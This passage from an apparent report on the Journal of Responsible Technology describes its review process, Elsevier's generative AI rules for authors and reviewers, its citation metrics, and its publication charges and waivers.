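Umbrello had already published an article in the journal on the role of engineers in harmonising human values for AI systems. It appeared in volume 10 in July 2022, a year after he became managing editor, and 4TU lists him as its only author.

Academic journals usually bar editors from decisions about their own papers and have a colleague handle the whole review. There is no evidence that anyone at the journal broke this rule, and banning editors from publishing there would deprive them of one of the obvious places for their work in a small field. But the rule is harder to apply to a managing editor, who may have access to the system that stores reviewers' names. If so, the journal would have to block that access to keep the review double-blind. A note on each editor's paper, naming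 the person who made the decision, would show readers that a colleague had made it.

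## How are papers reviewed, and who pays for them?

### From submission to publication

The journal publishes mostly articles. Journal Metrics, a website that draws on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, analysed 88 works from 2021 to 2024 and counted 78 articles, four editorials, four book reviews, one literature review and one correction. The journal's guide for authors may offer other types. One literature review in four years is few for a journal that now asks for them, but OpenAlex uses "article" broadly, so the 78 may include other literature reviews, as well as case studies or design fiction.

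Authors submit papers online, which at most Elsevier journals means through Editorial Manager. Elsevier's staff use AI tools to help them check that a submission is complete, follows the guidelines and meets research integrity standards. Editors also have software that compares a paper with the journal's scope, looks for duplicate submissions and suggests reviewers. Elsevier says the use of these tools varies by journal.

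A paper that passes these checks goes through what Elsevier's catalogue page calls "a full double-blind peer review process". Reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities, so authors have to keep their names and any obvious clues out of the manuscript. This should help newcomers and scholars without a university post, because reviewers cannot be swayed by a famous name. It works less well in a small field, where a reviewer may recognise a project from its fieldwork site or funding.

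An editor then decides whether to accept the paper. If the editor rejects it, Elsevier's transfer service may suggest another journal. The Journal of Responsible Technology publishes no acceptance rate, so it is hard to say how selective it is. Editage lists its "publication time" as 9, without a unit. This probably means nine weeks from submission to publication, which would be quick for a paper that needs reviewers from two disciplines. Journal Metrics has no figure for comparison, because PubMed, the medical literature database, holds too few of the journal's recent papers with the necessary dates.

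Authors choose between two Creative Commons licences for accepted papers, according to both Editage and the Max Planck Digital Library, which handles open-access agreements for Germany's Max Planck Society. Under CC BY, anyone may copy, translate or adapt the paper, even for profit, as long as they credit the authors. Under CC BY-NC-ND, others may share the paper only unchanged and non-commercially. For example, a firm that sells training in responsible innovation, as ORBIT's company does, could rework a CC BY paper into a course handbook, but would need permission to do the same with a CC BY-NC-ND paper. Jirotka and Stahl published their editorial under CC BY.

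Elsevier puts the finished article on its ScienceDirect website, where it is immediately and permanently free to read. If the journal later retracts the article, Elsevier does not refund the charge.

### The rules on generative AI

Elsevier sets the rules on generative AI for its journals centrally and last updated them in June 2026, in *Generative AI policies for journals*. Authors may use AI tools to summarise literature, look for gaps in research, generate ideas, organise a manuscript and improve its language. They remain responsible for everything in the paper and have to check every reference, because AI tools sometimes invent sources. Fabricated references can lead to rejection. Authors cannot name an AI tool as a co-author, since only a person can answer for the work.

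How authors used an AI tool determines what they must disclose and where. Suppose a team tests a chatbot that imitates the dead, then asks a different AI tool to reorganise the paper's discussion section. The chatbot is part of the research, so the team describes it in the methods section, with its name, version and developer. The team declares the reorganisation in a separate statement before the references, which names the tool, explains why they used it and accepts responsibility for the result. Spelling and grammar checks need no declaration.

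Elsevier lets authors use AI to draw a flow chart or a timeline if they say so in the caption. They may use it to plot data only if the plot comes directly from the data by a method others can repeat. They may not use it to create or alter primary images such as scans or photographs taken through a microscope. Elsevier also bars general-purpose image generators from graphical abstracts, the picture summaries that accompany some papers.

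These rules do not clearly cover design fiction, for which an author might want a realistic AI-generated picture of a product that does not exist. Elsevier allows AI for images that illustrate concepts, but its examples are all diagrams, so asking the editor first would be sensible.

Reviewers must not upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, even a "private" one that does not retain, share or learn from what people enter. They may use a private tool to improve the wording of their own report or to search for background literature, but they must disclose it. Editors are also barred from uploading manuscripts to AI tools outside Elsevier's systems, though they can use the company's own AI tools within those systems. Presumably, Elsevier can vouch for its own software but not for whatever tool a reviewer uses.

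Tyrone Zhang, a communications manager at Elsevier, presented the update as a matter of trust. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Zhang (2026) wrote that it matters whether people use AI responsibly, not whether they use it. Much of the system does depend on trust. Elsevier advises authors to keep records of their prompts and outputs in case an editor asks for them, but a reviewer who pasted a manuscript into a chatbot without disclosing it would be very hard to catch.

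### Indexing, output and citations

As of May 2026, Editage listed the journal as indexed in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). Indexing makes papers easier to find, and some universities and funders count only papers from journals in certain databases.

The journal is small, and its output is growing unevenly. Journal Metrics lists 7 works in 2020, 14 in 2021, 33 in 2022, 14 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. The total was 169 at the end of October 2026, which leaves 34 for the first ten months of that year.

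Journal Metrics also calculates a two-year citation average, which was 3.7 in its August 2026 data. This is the number of citations in 2025 to works from 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of those works. The calculation includes only about 42 works, so a few highly cited papers could change the result a good deal. Thirty-eight of the 88 works from 2021 to 2024 were among the most-cited 10% in the world for their subfield, year and type.

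That is a strong result for a young journal, but it depends on OpenAlex's odd sorting of papers into subfields. OpenAlex classes the journal partly under cognitive neuroscience, so Journal Metrics ranks it 218th of 1,171 neuroscience journals, a comparison that means very little. The journal's current CiteScore, the official measure based on Scopus, is unconfirmed.

### From free publication to a charge

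The Journal of Responsible Technology is gold open access, so authors or their institutions pay an article publishing charge (APC) for an accepted paper. Its predecessor, the ORBIT Journal, was free to publish in.

Jirotka and Stahl defended the change by saying that their small team had struggled with peer review and that the journal needed a professional publisher. They judged that a large publisher's resources outweighed the drawbacks of charging, and hoped that waivers would keep the journal open to "those who are most disadvantaged".

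The account of an overstretched team is believable, because the ORBIT Journal seems to have stopped after two volumes. But one short-lived journal is weak evidence that free-to-publish journals cannot last. Needing a publisher also does not mean that authors must pay, since a university, a funder or a learned society can pay instead. The editors did not explain whether they had looked for such a sponsor.

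The sums were modest at first. Elsevier's *Article Publishing Charge (APC) price list* (2021) gives the journal's charge in April 2021 as 1,140 euros before tax. Full payment for all 14 works published that year would have brought in just under 16,000 euros. Authors paid at most that much, and the journal may well have cost Elsevier more to run. A sponsor could conceivably have provided 16,000 euros, but ORBIT was not an obvious candidate because its own public grant was about to end.

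The editors knew that a publication fee would be contentious in a field committed to open science. Gold open access partly meets that ideal because anyone can read the results, but a fee makes publishing harder for some of the people RRI is meant to include.

### What the charge is now

The current charge is unconfirmed. Editage listed 1,300 euros in May 2026, and Journal Metrics listed 1,560 dollars in October 2026 as an estimate to verify with the journal. The two figures are equal at 1.20 dollars to the euro, so they may be the same price in different currencies. If 1,300 euros is right, the charge has risen by 14 per cent since April 2021. Elsevier displays the official price on the journal's home page.

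Elsevier says on its *Pricing* page that it bases each journal's charge on the journal's citation impact, its editorial and technical processes, the competition, market conditions and any other revenue. The charge therefore depends on more than the cost of handling a paper, and may rise if a journal is cited more. Elsevier charges the same under every licence for journals it owns. Learned societies and other third parties can set their own prices for journals that Elsevier publishes on their behalf, but it is unclear whether ORBIT can do so for this journal.

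### Who the waivers protect

As of 2026, the waivers depend on Research4Life, a programme that gives institutions in poorer countries free or cheap access to research. Elsevier waives the whole charge for authors in 69 countries (Group A) and half of it for authors in another 57 (Group B). The discount is automatic only if all the authors are in eligible countries. Anyone else who cannot afford the charge may ask for a waiver, which Elsevier considers "on a case-by-case basis at our discretion".

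Three philosophers with equally good papers could therefore face quite different bills, if the charge is 1,300 euros before tax.

A researcher at a Max Planck institute in Germany would probably pay nothing to publish in the journal, because the Max Planck Digital Library lists it as covered by an agreement for its authors. The library's entry does not give the payment terms, but the institution usually pays under such agreements. The agreement applies only if the researcher is the "submitting corresponding author", the person who sends in the paper and deals with the journal, and not a co-author on a paper somebody else submitted.

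The second philosopher works at a university in a Group A country and also pays nothing. In a Group B country the fee would be 650 euros, which could still be a lot on a local salary. If this philosopher writes the paper with a colleague in London, the automatic waiver no longer applies, because it requires all the authors to be in eligible countries. The London colleague's university may have an agreement that covers the paper, but if it doesn't, the two must pay or ask for an exception. This is awkward for a journal that wants international work, since a scholar in a poor country gets a better deal by writing alone.

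The third is an independent philosopher in Germany with no grant or university post, who must pay the full 1,300 euros plus any tax unless Elsevier agrees to a waiver. The ORBIT Journal would have published the same paper for free. An independent scholar could also write the paper with the Max Planck researcher, who would then submit it, but should not have to find a co-author to afford publication.

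The waivers therefore protect many authors in poor countries, as the editors hoped. They are not guaranteed to unfunded scholars in rich countries, scholars in middle-income countries outside Research4Life, or mixed teams without an institutional agreement. Elsevier may be generous with individual requests, but authors cannot count on that when choosing where to submit.

Elsevier is testing a different system elsewhere, in which the price depends on national income. Authors in India pay 20 per cent of the list price, those in South Africa 45 per cent and those in Brazil 65 per cent. UKSG's *Elsevier introduces APC geographical pricing pilot to support authors* quotes Elsevier's research managing director, Stuart Whayman, acknowledging that "economic disparities between regions" were one of the barriers to a more inclusive world of research.

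Elsevier's geographic pricing pilot covered 143 journals in January 2024, according to its support page *Geographical Pricing for Open Access (GPOA)*, and roughly 300 by 2026. The *Journal of Responsible Technology* was not on the July 2026 list, *Participating journals in the pilot for geographic pricing for open access*. If the journal joined, some authors in middle-income countries would benefit, but an independent scholar in Germany would not.

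Another large publisher already offers that scholar better terms. On the *Fees and pricing* page for one of its gold open-access journals, Cambridge University Press promises to waive the charge entirely for authors with neither grant funding nor an institutional agreement. The waiver depends on whether the author has funding, not on where the author lives. This weakens the editors' case a little, because it suggests that a journal can have a professional publisher without leaving unfunded authors to the publisher's discretion. It is unclear whether Elsevier would have agreed to such terms for a new journal in 2020.

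### The older journal's move to open access

Taylor & Francis's *Journal of Responsible Innovation* became fully open access a few months later, starting with volume 8 (2021). From January 2021, the publisher also opened all the earlier issues. The journal marked the decision with a December 2020 issue of 25 articles and perspectives, according to the Bassetti Foundation's *Journal of Responsible Innovation, Vol 7, Issue 3 reviewed* (2021).

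Its editor-in-chief, Erik Fisher, was also concerned about who would be able to publish. He expected the journal to keep "most if not all" of its authors, and mentioned graduate students, junior and independent scholars, and theoretical work without grant funding. He also hoped to reach scholars in a wider range of economies. The Bassetti Foundation's *Open Access*, which includes his remarks, does not explain how the journal would protect these groups from the publication charge. The foundation is not a neutral observer, since it has a seat on that journal's editorial board.

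The two journals now seem to charge authors about the same. LetPub, a commercial listing, gives the older journal's charge as 1,344 pounds or 1,680 dollars, while Researcher.Life gives 1,250 pounds. Neither figure is official. LetPub also lists waivers as available but doesn't specify who qualifies.

Readers gained much more from the older journal's change, because open access gave them free access to every issue back to 2014. The ORBIT Journal had always been free to read, so its move to Elsevier could not save readers money.
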